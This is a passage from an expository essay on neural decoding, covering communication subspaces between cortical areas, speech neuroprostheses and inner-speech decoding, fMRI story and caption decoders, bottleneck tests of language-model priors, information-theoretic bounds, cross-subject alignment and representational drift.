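Minnick and colleagues also tested decoding. On 75.7 per cent of trials, a simple classifier using the model's predicted rates identified which of three possible responses the mouse made. Classifiers using the raw spikes from the same half-second did so on 70 to 71 per cent. Both used the same neurons and the same period, so the gain came from better use of the recording, not from additional context. In a second set of recordings, from the International Brain Laboratory, accuracy did not improve for the response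 (85.1 against 85.2 per cent) but rose by two percentage points for the side on which the stimulus appeared.

### What one area passes to another

Brain areas that communicate don't necessarily share all their activity. In 2019, Semedo and colleagues recorded from V1 and the next visual area, V2, in anaesthetised monkeys. They looked at fluctuations around the average response and found that only a few patterns in V1 helped predict the fluctuations in V2. They called this set of patterns a *communication subspace*.

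In a linear model, the activity of the receiving area B depends on that of the sending area A as

r_B = W r_A + noise

where W is a table of weights with one row for each cell in B and one column for each cell in A. If A has 100 recorded cells and B has 30, W has 3,000 entries. A communication subspace of three dimensions means that W can be written as

W = U Vᵀ

where V has three columns and U has three as well. Multiplying by Vᵀ reduces the 100 rates in A to three weighted sums, and U distributes those sums over the 30 cells in B. Any change in A that leaves the three sums alone has no predicted effect on B, and 97 of the 100 independent directions in A are of that kind.

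Suppose area A has two cells with firing rates r₁ and r₂, and area B responds only to their sum, r₁ + r₂. If the first cell's rate rises by 5 spikes per second and the second's falls by 5, the pattern in A changes but B's input stays the same. A third area that responds to r₁ − r₂ would register a change of 10 spikes per second.

Predicting one group of V1 cells from another took more dimensions than predicting V2 cells from V1, so simple activity in V1 alone does not explain why the subspace was narrow. The V1 patterns that best predicted V2 were also not the ones that varied most within V1, so V1 activity could fluctuate widely with little change in V2.

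This weakens step 3. The activity of B does depend on A, but a decoder that reads B and wants to account for that dependence needs three numbers from A and not the state of all its cells. Suppose A depends in turn on a further area, C. The effect of C on B by way of A is the product of two such tables of weights, and it can't have more dimensions than the narrower of them. It can even be zero, if the patterns that C produces in A are not among those that A passes on. So the chain of causes may reach the whole cortex while the amount that matters for one local pattern shrinks along the way. (Real areas also have direct connections and several indirect routes, each of which may add a few dimensions.)

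A narrow channel between two areas limits how much of one area's activity can be decoded from the other. Recordings from B can't recover patterns that stay within A. If the precise angle of a grating affects only those patterns, decoding it requires electrodes in A, and recording from the rest of the cortex would not help.

The channel may also change with circumstances. Steinmetz and colleagues used a related method to find patterns in pairs of mouse brain areas that varied together at different delays. Activity in visual cortex predicted activity in frontal cortex about 40 milliseconds later, but only during roughly the last 200 milliseconds before a movement. Neither frontal cortex activity nor midbrain activity consistently came before the other.

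This correlation does not prove that anything passed from one area to the other. A third area may have driven both, with a longer delay to one of them, and the estimated subspace would then describe their shared input. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by briefly silencing the first area and checking whether the predicted part of the second area's activity disappears.

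## Reading speech, images and silent thought from part of the cortex

Removing part of a brain recording and testing what a decoder can still identify can show how much cortex the decoder needs. Haxby and colleagues did this in 2001 with fMRI scans of six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. They split each person's data in half, averaged the activity for each category within each half, and compared categories two at a time. For example, the decoder recognised cats if the cat pattern from one half was more similar to the cat pattern from the other half than to the shoe pattern from that other half.

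All the voxels came from ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where some parts respond most strongly to faces and others to houses. When Haxby and colleagues left out the voxels that responded most to the categories in question, accuracy fell only slightly. Voxels that responded most to one category also had weaker responses to the others, and these differed enough to tell those categories apart.

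The strongest voxels therefore added little once the decoder had the other voxels, although they carried plenty of information on their own. Whether the brain itself uses the weaker responses is a separate question. The test was fairly easy, since each comparison involved only two categories and each pattern was an average over many pictures.

### When a scan covers the right place and misses the content

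Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* describes a 2015 study in which Dubois and colleagues showed macaques the faces of five men, each from five angles. Electrodes in the face-selective temporal cortex of four monkeys detected neurons selective for the angle of the face and neurons selective for the man's identity. A decoder using fMRI scans of five monkeys, one of which also had electrodes, could read the angle accurately but could not identify the man.

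Dubois and colleagues suggest that cells preferring the same angle lie close together, while cells preferring the same face are scattered. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 cells that prefer face A and 1,000 that prefer face B, and each cell fires 12 spikes a second for its preferred face and 8 for the other. The voxel then produces 20,000 spikes a second for either face. If 1,200 of the cells preferred A and 800 preferred B, it would produce 20,800 for A and 19,200 for B, and a sensitive enough scanner could tell the faces apart.

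Scanning more of the brain at the same resolution would help only if the identity cells in another region were clustered. A few electrodes in the right patch would do better than a low-resolution scan of the whole cortex.

### From electrodes to sentences

Decoding speech is a much harder test than decoding eight categories of picture, because a person may want to say anything. A speech implant records from the cortex while someone who can't speak intelligibly tries to talk, and converts the activity into text. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in area 6v, which helps to control the face and mouth, and two in area 44, part of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with producing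 speech.

Area 44 was nearly useless for this purpose. The researchers used a simple classifier to identify what the woman was attempting from one second of neural activity. With activity from area 44, it was right less than 12 per cent of the time. With activity from area 6v, its accuracy was 92 per cent for 33 face and mouth movements, 62 per cent for 39 phonemes (the sounds that make up words) and 94 per cent for 50 words.

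The sentence decoder therefore used only the 128 electrodes in area 6v. These sit on two arrays, each 3.2 millimetres square, that cover about 20 square millimetres in total, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the surface of the cortex. This small patch can be enough because the signals for jaw, larynx, lips and tongue are mixed together within each array.

Software first counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, a rough count of nearby spikes, and measures the signal's power in the frequency range of spikes. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, converts these measurements into a probability for each phoneme every 80 milliseconds. The network therefore uses temporal context, but this context comes from the same electrodes. A language model then combines the phoneme probabilities with the statistics of English to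 find the most probable sentence.

### What the language model adds

The language model acts as a prior and can outweigh the neural evidence. The network tends to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, such as B and P. Suppose the network makes "pat" 1.5 times as probable as "bat", but the sentence so far has been about baseball, so the language model makes "bat" ten times as probable as "pat". The combined odds are then 10/1.5, or about 6.7 to 1, in favour of "bat". This usually corrects a mistake, but if the woman was trying to say "pat", it introduces one, and the resulting sentence still looks normal.

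Willett and colleagues measured errors before and after applying the language model. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the number of phonemes or words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the phoneme error rate before was 19.7 per cent, and the word error rate after was 23.8 per cent.

A word is right only if all its phonemes are, so those two figures are less similar than they look. If each phoneme independently had a 0.803 probability of being correct, a four-phoneme word would be right 0.803⁴, or 42 per cent, of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that taking the network's top prediction for each phoneme would get more than half of such words wrong.

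Two other comparisons show the effect of the prior more directly. When the researchers reprocessed the same recordings with a better language model, the word error rate dropped from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent. When the woman used sentences made from a list of 50 words, the rate was 9.1 per cent, even though the network made slightly more phoneme errors (21.4 per cent). With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, accuracy was already about as low as with the full 125,000.

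Willett and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't rely too much on the language model. That seems fair for phonemes, since the network gets about four in five right without it, but readable sentences depend on it much more. In either case, the help came from knowledge of English, not from recording more of the cortex.

Adding the upper array in area 6v to the lower one also reduced word errors, from 32 to 21 per cent in an offline analysis. The upper array probably helped mainly by adding electrodes, rather than because of its location. In a separate test with varying numbers of electrodes, each doubling multiplied the error rate by about 0.57, which would have taken 32 per cent down to 18, slightly below the 21 per cent achieved with both arrays.

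Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, doubled the number of electrodes to 256 in a man with ALS. They put two arrays in area 6v and one each in primary motor cortex and area 55b, a nearby area involved in speech. On the first day, after half an hour of training data, the system got 0.44 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, with a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 9.8 per cent wrong. The error rate later settled at about 2.5 per cent.

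Extrapolating the trend in the earlier study gives an error rate of about 14 per cent for 256 electrodes, so the extra electrodes probably don't account for the whole improvement. The language models were also better, and the man spoke more slowly, at about 32 words a minute compared with the woman's 62. In free conversation, which had no script to check against, the error rate was 3.7 per cent for the sentences whose intended wording the researchers could establish.

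| System and what the user did | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, attempted speech | 128 | 50 | 9.1% |
| Willett and colleagues, attempted speech | 128 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, attempted speech, first day | 256 | 50 | 0.44% |
| Card and colleagues, attempted speech, final sessions | 256 | 125,000 | 2.5% |

Electrodes on the brain's surface can also support speech. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, one such system reached a median of 78 words a minute with a 25 per cent word error rate. Card and colleagues give its vocabulary as 1,024 words. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a man with severe paralysis silently tried to say code words for letters, such as "alpha" for A. That system also used signals from the hand area of cortex as a supplementary control, so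 a second area did help, though the user could produce the extra signal deliberately.

### Inner speech

*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* argues that an inference counts as mind reading only if the subject isn't intentionally producing words or other conventional symbols during the test. Devices that read the brain's commands to the speech muscles would fail this condition, and so would the implants described above, because a person who attempts to speak is trying to communicate.

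Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, came closer to decoding private thought. They recorded from the motor cortex of four people with paralysis while they attempted to say words, imagined saying them, heard them or read them silently. In one participant, a classifier choosing among seven words was right 97.9 per cent of the time for attempted speech and 72.6 per cent for one form of inner speech, compared with 14.3 per cent expected by chance.

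The patterns for a word were similar in all these situations, but weaker when the person only imagined it. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore also read some inner speech. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) reports consistent results from brain scans of eight people who imagined syllables softly or loudly. Activity in speech motor areas rose with how loud the inner speech seemed, so quiet inner speech may be harder to decode.

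A word's pattern can be similar whether a person is trying to say it or only thinking it, so a decoder could confuse the two. This ambiguity resembles cases in which one cell's activity fits several contents. Kunz and colleagues found that the electrodes that recorded the word also picked up the information needed to tell attempts from imagination. Attempted and imagined words differed along a further direction in the activity, which they call the motor-intent dimension. When they removed it, the decoder identified words about as well as before but often confused attempts with imagination.

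For imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, three participants had word error rates of 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, two participants had error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. The arrays and much of the software were the same as in the work on attempted speech, so the main differences are probably the weaker signal and the smaller amount of training data. The training data included up to an hour of inner speech, added to earlier recordings of attempted speech.

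In all of these tests, the researchers told people what to imagine. To look for unprompted inner speech, they asked one participant to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions, guessing that she would silently repeat something like "up, right, up". While she waited to move, they could decode all three directions above chance from an array in area 6v. They could not decode the direction when she had only one arrow to remember, or the directions when she had to reproduce a drawn line instead. The signal was stronger when they asked her to use words to remember the arrows than when they asked her to picture them. Together, these controls make a good case that the electrodes picked up silent words and not a plan to move the hand. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while she was making the movement.

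A counting task separated the neural evidence from the language model's prior more clearly. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words. The decoder's language model could output only numbers and treated each one independently, so it did not favour counting upwards. The decoded numbers still rose over the course of a trial, so their order must have come from the neural recording.

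With the ordinary large-vocabulary model, the decoder found far fewer numbers, about 0.45 per trial in one participant and 2 in the other, but still more than when the same people imagined unrelated sentences. Kunz and colleagues also prompted people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers did not publish the few plausible phrases, because they couldn't tell whether these matched what anyone had been thinking.

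### Stories from a brain scan

Scans of the whole brain allow a different test, since a missing region can no longer explain a decoder's failures. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues used brain scans to decode stories that people heard or imagined, and to describe silent films they watched. According to Discover, each volunteer had first spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories.

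The decoder follows Bayes' rule quite closely. An early GPT language model generates candidates for the next word and supplies the prior p(x). A second model, fitted to the person's training scans, predicts the brain activity that each candidate should evoke and supplies the codebook term p(r | x). The decoder keeps the words whose predicted activity best fits the actual scan.

fMRI makes the prior especially important. The response to a single word spreads over roughly ten seconds, and at a conversational 160 words a minute, 27 words go by in that time. The scan can show what a passage was about much better than it can show the exact words. In an example quoted by Discover, a listener heard a narrator who didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away and who then told someone to leave her alone. The decoded version kept the screaming, the crying and the demand to be left alone, but it changed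 who was speaking and added a line about not being hurt.

Tang and colleagues also decoded continuous language from several cortical networks individually. This fits the mouse recordings, in which signals about an upcoming movement appeared in nearly every area.

Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that the decoder couldn't reproduce the story people were hearing if they stopped attending to it and instead silently named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story. When two stories played at once, listeners could choose which one it decoded by attending to that story.

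The scanner still covered the whole cortex, so too little coverage didn't cause this failure. The ignored story still reached the participants' ears, and auditory cortex probably carried plenty of information about its sound, but this decoder wasn't designed to read that information because it was trained on the meaning of stories people were following.

### Captions without the language areas

Tang's decoder was trained on language, but Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, trained one on brain activity from six people who watched short videos without words. Other people captioned the videos, and a language model converted each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The decoder, which was linear, learned to predict those numbers from fMRI.

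To turn the predicted numbers into a sentence, the method starts from a single uninformative token. A second language model repeatedly suggests words to insert or replace, and the program keeps the versions whose meaning best matches the numbers decoded from the brain. When the description produced after 100 rounds was compared with 100 captions, it was closest to the correct one about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

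The participants then recalled the videos. For those who did this best, the method picked the right caption nearly 40 per cent of the time, even though it had not been trained on recall. Horikawa averaged five scans for each video or memory, but he also got comprehensible descriptions and reasonable accuracy from single scans.

He repeated the analysis without the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond to language. Accuracy remained almost 50 per cent for viewed videos and fell only slightly for recalled ones. The language network alone gave much poorer results. Evidently, a decoder can write a sentence about a scene without the areas that would put it into words. But the decoder still used nearly all the rest of the brain, so the test doesn't show how small a region would be enough.

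Some of the sentence's structure came from the brain data rather than the second language model. When Horikawa trained another set of decoders on captions with their words in random order, the output contained relevant words in an incoherent sequence, even though the same language model was suggesting them. In the main analysis, shuffling the words of a finished description almost always made it a worse match for the decoded numbers.

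They may not have supplied all of it. A video of a dog biting a man has the same components as one of a man biting a dog, and the ordinary web videos in the experiment didn't test such reversals. A decoder that recognised a dog, a man and a bite could usually infer who bit whom from what normally happens. Horikawa acknowledges this, and describes the method as interpreting brain activity in words rather than literally reconstructing what is in the mind.

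### How fluent output overstates what was read

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much brain data such methods actually use. One of the methods they tested, BrainDiffuser, takes about 14,000 voxels from visual cortex and uses them to guide an image generator towards the picture a person saw. Mayo and colleagues inserted a bottleneck:

z = G x

Here x is the list of voxel values, z is a much shorter list of L numbers, and G is a table of learned weights. The image generator gets only z. This is the same kind of narrow channel as the communication subspace between two brain areas, except that the experimenters choose its width, L.

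With a bottleneck of 50 numbers (L = 50), the reconstructions scored 75 to 100 per cent as high as the originals, depending on the similarity measure. Those 50 numbers varied along only about 16 independent directions. Even narrow bottlenecks preserved brightness, contrast and edges, but only wider ones preserved the kind of object in the picture.

Mayo and colleagues also replaced the brain data with random noise to see what the generator produces by itself. The resulting images scored about 0.48 on a common measure that compares pictures by their content. Perfect decoding would have scored only 0.88, because the generator itself is limited. A score of 0.68 is therefore only halfway between having no brain data and decoding it perfectly.

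Each of the 50 numbers is a weighted sum that can draw on all 14,000 voxels, and adding up many voxels reduces noise. Most of the weight fell on early visual cortex, but the experiment measured how many combinations of voxels the generator needs, not how many voxels it needs. Decoding from only 50 voxels would probably work much worse. Fifty numbers can also hold far more than the 20 bits needed to pick one picture out of a million.

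The same test on Tang's method shows more plainly that fluent output is not evidence of successful decoding. In one passage, the speaker talks about a woman who, like her, comes from up north, went to college and has a cool job washing dogs. With the full recording, the decoder produced a passage about a woman at the same university with a degree in psychology. With the bottleneck narrowed to a single number, it produced a passage about someone being sick in a bathroom. Both were fluent because the language model produces grammatical text regardless of brain activity. Only the theme of college suggests that the output from the full recording contained anything from the scan.

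With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, compared with about 90,000 in the full scan, the language decoder kept half of its performance on a measure of meaning and a quarter or less on two measures of wording. Mayo and colleagues warn that these percentages are hard to interpret because the full decoder scored only a little above chance.

*Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system designed to work around this problem. The system uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. It first matches the EEG to keywords from a fixed vocabulary, and then a language model writes a sentence around them. The paper reports that the EEG supplied information about particular sentences beyond what the language model could guess, but it describes the system as recovering compressed meaning, not the full wording. The keywords are therefore more trustworthy than the sentence.

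### Choosing from a list and reading without one

Many decoders choose from a list. In *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns* (Nawa and Ando, 2014), eleven people either counted down or remembered emotional episodes from their lives, for 32 seconds at a time. From a single scan of the whole brain, a classifier identified which of two tasks a person was doing with an average accuracy of up to 82 per cent. The participants were free to choose their memories, but the classifier identified only the kind of task, not what they remembered.

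Accuracies from lists of different lengths can be compared in bits. If a decoder chooses among M equally likely options and is wrong with probability e, the recording must have supplied at least

log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). This follows from a standard result called Fano's inequality. The recording may have supplied more, if some of the decoder's mistakes were closer to the truth than others.

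| Options | Recording | Correct | Bits needed | Bits supplied, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mental tasks (Nawa and Ando) | One whole-brain scan | 82% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 7 imagined words (Kunz and colleagues) | Array in area 6v | 72.6% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 39 attempted phonemes (Willett and colleagues) | 128 electrodes in area 6v | 62% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 attempted words (Willett and colleagues) | 128 electrodes in area 6v | 94% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
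| 100 captions of viewed videos (Horikawa) | Whole-brain scans, averaged over five viewings | 50% | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 captions of recalled videos, best participants (Horikawa) | Whole-brain scans, averaged over five recalls | 40% | 6.6 | 1.7 |

For the 50 attempted words, the rest of the cortex could add at most 0.7 bits to what the local pattern provides. This is about the most direct counterexample to the whole-cortex claim in the evidence, at least for this kind of content. The contents in the table differ too much to compare the instruments fairly, but covering the whole brain clearly doesn't guarantee more information than a good recording from one small patch.

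Decoders often work without a list of possible answers by making many small choices. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes how Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed images from single fMRI measurements of visual cortex. There were 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, too many to list or show during training, but each was a grid of 100 squares, so the decoder had to make only 100 choices between two options. Speech implants similarly assemble any of 125,000 words from 39 phonemes.

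This can also work for meaning, if researchers can describe it with numbers that also apply to new examples. Horikawa tested his decoder on videos it had not been trained on. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, to record 723 people who read or listened to five million words. Their system could decode some words that were not in its training data.

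In each of these cases, the experimenters knew in advance what the parts were and how they combined. The list of parts was short, even where the parts could form an enormous number of different contents. Nobody has a list of parts for thoughts in general.

### What remains undecoded

Unprompted thought, which is what people usually mean by mind reading, mostly cannot be decoded yet. The successes have been partial and narrow: silent counting was detectable in motor cortex, and Horikawa notes that earlier studies decoded individual components of dreams. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking.

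More coverage might help with thoughts that aren't in words, since the arrays in that study covered only small parts of motor cortex. Kunz and colleagues suggest that an inner monologue may not be a definite sequence of words, in which case better electrodes in speech areas would not produce one. Resolution might also matter, since two memories of the same friend could depend on scattered cells in the same voxels, like the identities of the five men's faces.

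The most obvious shortage, though, is of labelled examples. Sixteen hours of stories at 160 words a minute give a decoder about 150,000 words whose timing the experimenters know exactly. To label spontaneous thought, they have to ask the person to report it. *Inner experience in the scanner* describes an attempt to combine fMRI with careful reports of sampled moments of experience. The researchers could compare, for instance, moments when a woman was speaking inwardly with moments when she was hearing something inwardly. One such report every five minutes would produce 192 labels in 16 hours, and each report interrupts the thought it describes.

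Someone who believes that Paris is in France goes on believing it while asleep or thinking about lunch. This standing belief presumably persists in the connections between neurons, which a recording of activity doesn't measure, so even a recording of every spike in the cortex might contain no trace of it at that moment. An experimenter can bring the belief to mind by asking about it, and might then decode a yes or a no. But the experimenter has to know which belief to ask about, and the question has already reduced the possibilities to two.

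A person's reasons lie somewhere in between. Suppose somebody picks up an umbrella, either because rain is forecast or because it's time to return it to a friend. The hand movement may be the same in both cases, so motor cortex might not distinguish them, and recordings from other areas could help. Experimenters can decode a simple kind of reason when they control it. Siegel and colleagues gave monkeys a rule to respond to either colour or motion, and found information about the rule in all six areas they recorded. Outside the laboratory nobody assigns the rule, so labels usually come from the person's own explanation, which may be wrong. Recording the entire cortex would not show the experimenter which explanations to trust.

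## Learning what a pattern stands for in a particular brain

Researchers can build a codebook once and reuse it, but they usually have to build a new one for each brain. The story decoder from Tang and colleagues required 16 hours of labelled scans per volunteer.

Recording more of the cortex doesn't reduce the amount of labelled data needed. Suppose 512 numbers describe a picture, and each voxel's response is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Each voxel then has 512 unknown weights, so the experimenter needs responses to at least 512 pictures to determine them, and more if the noise is strong. A second voxel adds another 512 unknown weights.

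Other people's brains can make up some of the shortage. Write W for the codebook and D for the labelled recordings from the new person. Then

p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) p(W)

The prior p(W) is how plausible each codebook is before the person enters the scanner. It is separate from p(x), the prior over the contents. If brains resemble one another, recordings from earlier volunteers can rule out most codebooks in advance, and a small D may be enough to choose among the rest.

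### Aligning one brain with another

The obvious way to transfer a codebook is to match brains by anatomy, but the same spot in two brains often responds to different things. In 2011 Haxby and colleagues introduced *hyperalignment*, which matches brains by their responses. Volunteers watch the same film, so each moment of it evokes a pattern in everyone. Let A be a table of one person's responses, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and let B be the same table for another person. The method looks for the rotation R (possibly including a reflection) that brings the second table as close as possible to the first:

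minimise ‖A − BR‖² subject to RᵀR = I

The singular value decomposition BᵀA = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S only stretches, gives the solution R = UVᵀ.

For example, a decoder might use two voxels from each person, with responses measured relative to their averages. One moment of the film evokes (3, 1) in Anna and (−1, 3) in Ben, and another evokes (1, 2) in Anna and (−2, 1) in Ben. The rotation that turns Ben's (u, v) into (v, −u) matches both pairs. If Ben later shows the pattern (−4, 2), the decoder converts it to (2, 4) and looks that up in Anna's codebook. Finding the rotation doesn't require labels for the film, as long as Anna and Ben are known to have seen the same thing at the same moment.

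A rotation preserves the distances between patterns, so the method works only to the extent that the two brains share those distances. Brains seem to share them to a large extent in ventral temporal cortex. Haxby and colleagues aligned data from that region in a common space of 35 dimensions, using volunteers who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. A classifier trained on other people's aligned data then did about as well as one trained on the person's own data, and much better than one using anatomical alignment.

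Data from other people help most when the new person has supplied little. Thual (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment*, reports that aligning data across people works better than training a decoder on one person when less than 100 minutes of that person's data is available. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, found that collecting more data per person was more effective than adding people.

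### Shared groups of voxels

Hyperalignment in this form needs everyone to see the same stimuli. Many image decoders use the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw about 9,000 pictures of their own and only about 1,000 in common. *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches individual voxels by what they respond to. It builds on the model from *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (2024), which learns a list of numbers for each voxel summarising its response to features of a picture. Voxels with similar lists go into the same group, whichever brain they come from, so each person's roughly 40,000 voxels are sorted into 128 groups that everyone shares.

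Brain-IT multiplies each voxel's activity by a learned list of 512 numbers and combines the voxels in each of 128 groups into a summary. A network relates the summaries to one another and predicts the picture's content and rough layout. An image generator then turns these predictions into a picture.

For a new person, Brain-IT adjusts only the voxels' lists, which contain about 20 million numbers, far more than an hour of scanning could determine by itself. Keeping the rest of the network fixed limits which lists could work, and the earlier model supplies their starting values. That model also predicts how the new person's brain would respond to extra photographs, and Brain-IT trains on those predictions too.

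The table compares Brain-IT with MindEye2, an earlier system. The third column gives the accuracy when choosing which of two pictures a reconstruction matches, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| System | Data from the person | Correct picture of two | Correlation of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 93.0% | 0.32 |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 79.2% | 0.20 |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 96.4% | 0.39 |
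| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 93.0% | 0.33 |

On these measures, Brain-IT does about as well with one hour of data as MindEye2 does with 40. With only 15 minutes of data from one person, Brain-IT still scored 91.3 per cent on the two-picture test. But Beliy and colleagues warn that such scores make the problem look nearly solved. With all 40 hours of that person's data and 1,000 pictures to choose from, Brain-IT was right 39 per cent of the time and MindEye2 24 per cent.

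The exact grouping matters less than one might expect. With the full recordings, 8 groups and groups based on anatomical position both scored 95.6 per cent on the two-picture test. Much of the accuracy therefore probably comes from the individual voxel lists. In Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, Beliy cautions that the final polishing can add details that don't come from the brain data.

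### Two hundred pictures and no retraining

BrainCoDec, the system in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026), adapts to a new person without changing any of its weights. The person's labelled examples are part of its input. It works in two steps:

ωₖ = T({(x₁, β₁ₖ), …, (xₙ, βₙₖ)})

x̂ = P({(ω₁, β₁), …, (ωₘ, βₘ)})

For each voxel k, a network T first estimates the voxel's weights, ωₖ, from its responses β to n known pictures. A second network, P, then combines the weights with the voxels' responses to an unknown picture and estimates the picture's description, x̂. P accepts different numbers of voxels and doesn't need their locations, so the subjects' brains don't have to match anatomically and the subjects don't have to see the same pictures.

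The researchers trained the system on three people and tested it on a fourth, using 200 labelled pictures from that person. It ranked the correct picture first among hundreds of candidates 22.7 per cent of the time, averaged over four such tests. Versions also trained on the person's own data reached 27.2 per cent, only 4.5 percentage points higher. MindEye2 with anatomical alignment and no retraining reached about 3 per cent.

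BrainCoDec describes pictures with 512 numbers in this test, so 200 examples can't determine a voxel's weights without data from other brains. Training on other brains also matters in the second step. When the researchers replaced P with a direct search for the description that best reproduced the voxels' responses, accuracy fell below 2 per cent.

With 200 pictures and 4,000 voxels, the system did about as well as with all of the roughly 9,000 pictures and every voxel in higher visual cortex. Hiding the face-selective areas barely affected its descriptions of pictures that strongly activated those areas, but hiding the scene-selective areas made its descriptions of scenes somewhat worse. On a different scanner, with only 20 labelled pictures from each new person, it picked the right one of 20 test pictures 31 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

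### Moving a language decoder to someone new

People who could benefit from a language decoder may be unable to provide the usual training data, which is hours of brain responses to stories. *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025) points out that people who have trouble producing language often have trouble understanding it too. An earlier version of the work, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), trained decoders on reference participants and transferred them to another person, after using responses to stories and films to align their brains.

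*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes a model trained on one person's responses to five hours of stories, then transferred to another person using both people's responses to silent films. The transfer works because many brain regions respond to the same concepts in language and in vision.

However, a film can align only the kinds of pattern it evokes. If Anna's and Ben's patterns had each varied along a single line throughout the film, the experimenter could match those lines but not the directions at right angles to them. A silent film of a dog chasing a ball would probably be little help in aligning the patterns for "unless" or "next year".

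### When a codebook goes out of date

A codebook can also stop fitting the brain it came from. In *representational drift*, neurons change their tuning over days or weeks while behaviour stays much the same. Ziv and colleagues reported in 2013 that when mice returned to a familiar place over 45 days, a different set of hippocampal cells was active each day. Any two days' sets shared only about 15 to 25 per cent of their cells, but the shared cells kept the same place fields. If 300 cells were active on one day, roughly 45 to 75 of them would still be usable on another, which may be enough to locate the animal.

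Schoonover and colleagues found a more complete loss in 2021, in the part of mouse cortex that processes smell. A classifier trained on the first day was close to chance at identifying odours after 32 days. The activity still distinguished the odours on any given day, but the patterns that corresponded to each odour had changed. Drift was slower for an odour the mice smelled daily, and sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

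Recording the whole cortex wouldn't solve this, because the codebook for the other areas might be just as old. The experimenter can collect new labels, or use the structure of the recorded population, which often changes less than its individual cells. Suppose a few shared signals z explain most of the activity on the first day:

r = Az + noise

Each row of A shows how strongly one cell follows each signal. On a later day, the experimenter fits the same kind of model without labels and gets A′ and z′. The new model's axes are arbitrary, but if some cells haven't changed, the experimenter can use their rows to find the rotation R for which A′R ≈ A. The old decoder can then take Rᵀz′ as input.

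Degenhart and colleagues used this approach in 2020 with monkeys that controlled a cursor through electrodes in motor cortex. The monkeys regained good control after severe, abrupt disruptions to the recordings, even though the method used no information about where they meant to move the cursor. Gallego and colleagues, also in 2020, decoded monkeys' reaches reliably for up to two years after aligning the shared signals, while fixed decoders that used the cells directly got much worse. Their alignment compared reaches to the same targets, so it used some knowledge of behaviour.

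The prior can also supply labels for retraining the decoder. Fan and colleagues (2023) worked with a man with paralysis who wrote by imagining handwriting. A language model corrected the decoded text, and the decoder retrained itself, treating the corrected text as what he had intended to write. The decoder stayed about 94 per cent accurate over 403 days.

### What a colour circle leaves open

All of these methods rely on a known reference, such as a shared film, a few labelled pictures or some cells that haven't changed. Without one, only the relations between patterns can be used to work out what each pattern stands for. How much those relations determine depends on their symmetry.

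If six patterns stand for red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and are evenly spaced around a circle in that order, the similarity between any two depends only on how many steps apart they are. Someone given the similarities without the names can work out the circle, but not which pattern stands for which colour, because moving every name one place along or reversing their order leaves all the similarities unchanged.

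There are 720 ways to assign six color names to six patterns, so identifying the right one takes 9.5 bits. The similarities between the patterns rule out all but 12 assignments (six rotations, each in two directions), which provides 5.9 bits. Measuring the similarities more precisely can't provide the other 3.6 bits. Learning which pattern is red leaves two possible assignments, and learning which is yellow then leaves one.

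An irregularity in the similarities can also narrow down which pattern stands for which colour. If red and yellow are more alike than any other neighbouring pair, only two assignments remain, because red and yellow could still be swapped along with the colours on either side. A second irregularity elsewhere could rule out one of the two. But the reader has to know beforehand which colours the irregularities involve, perhaps from other people's colour similarities.

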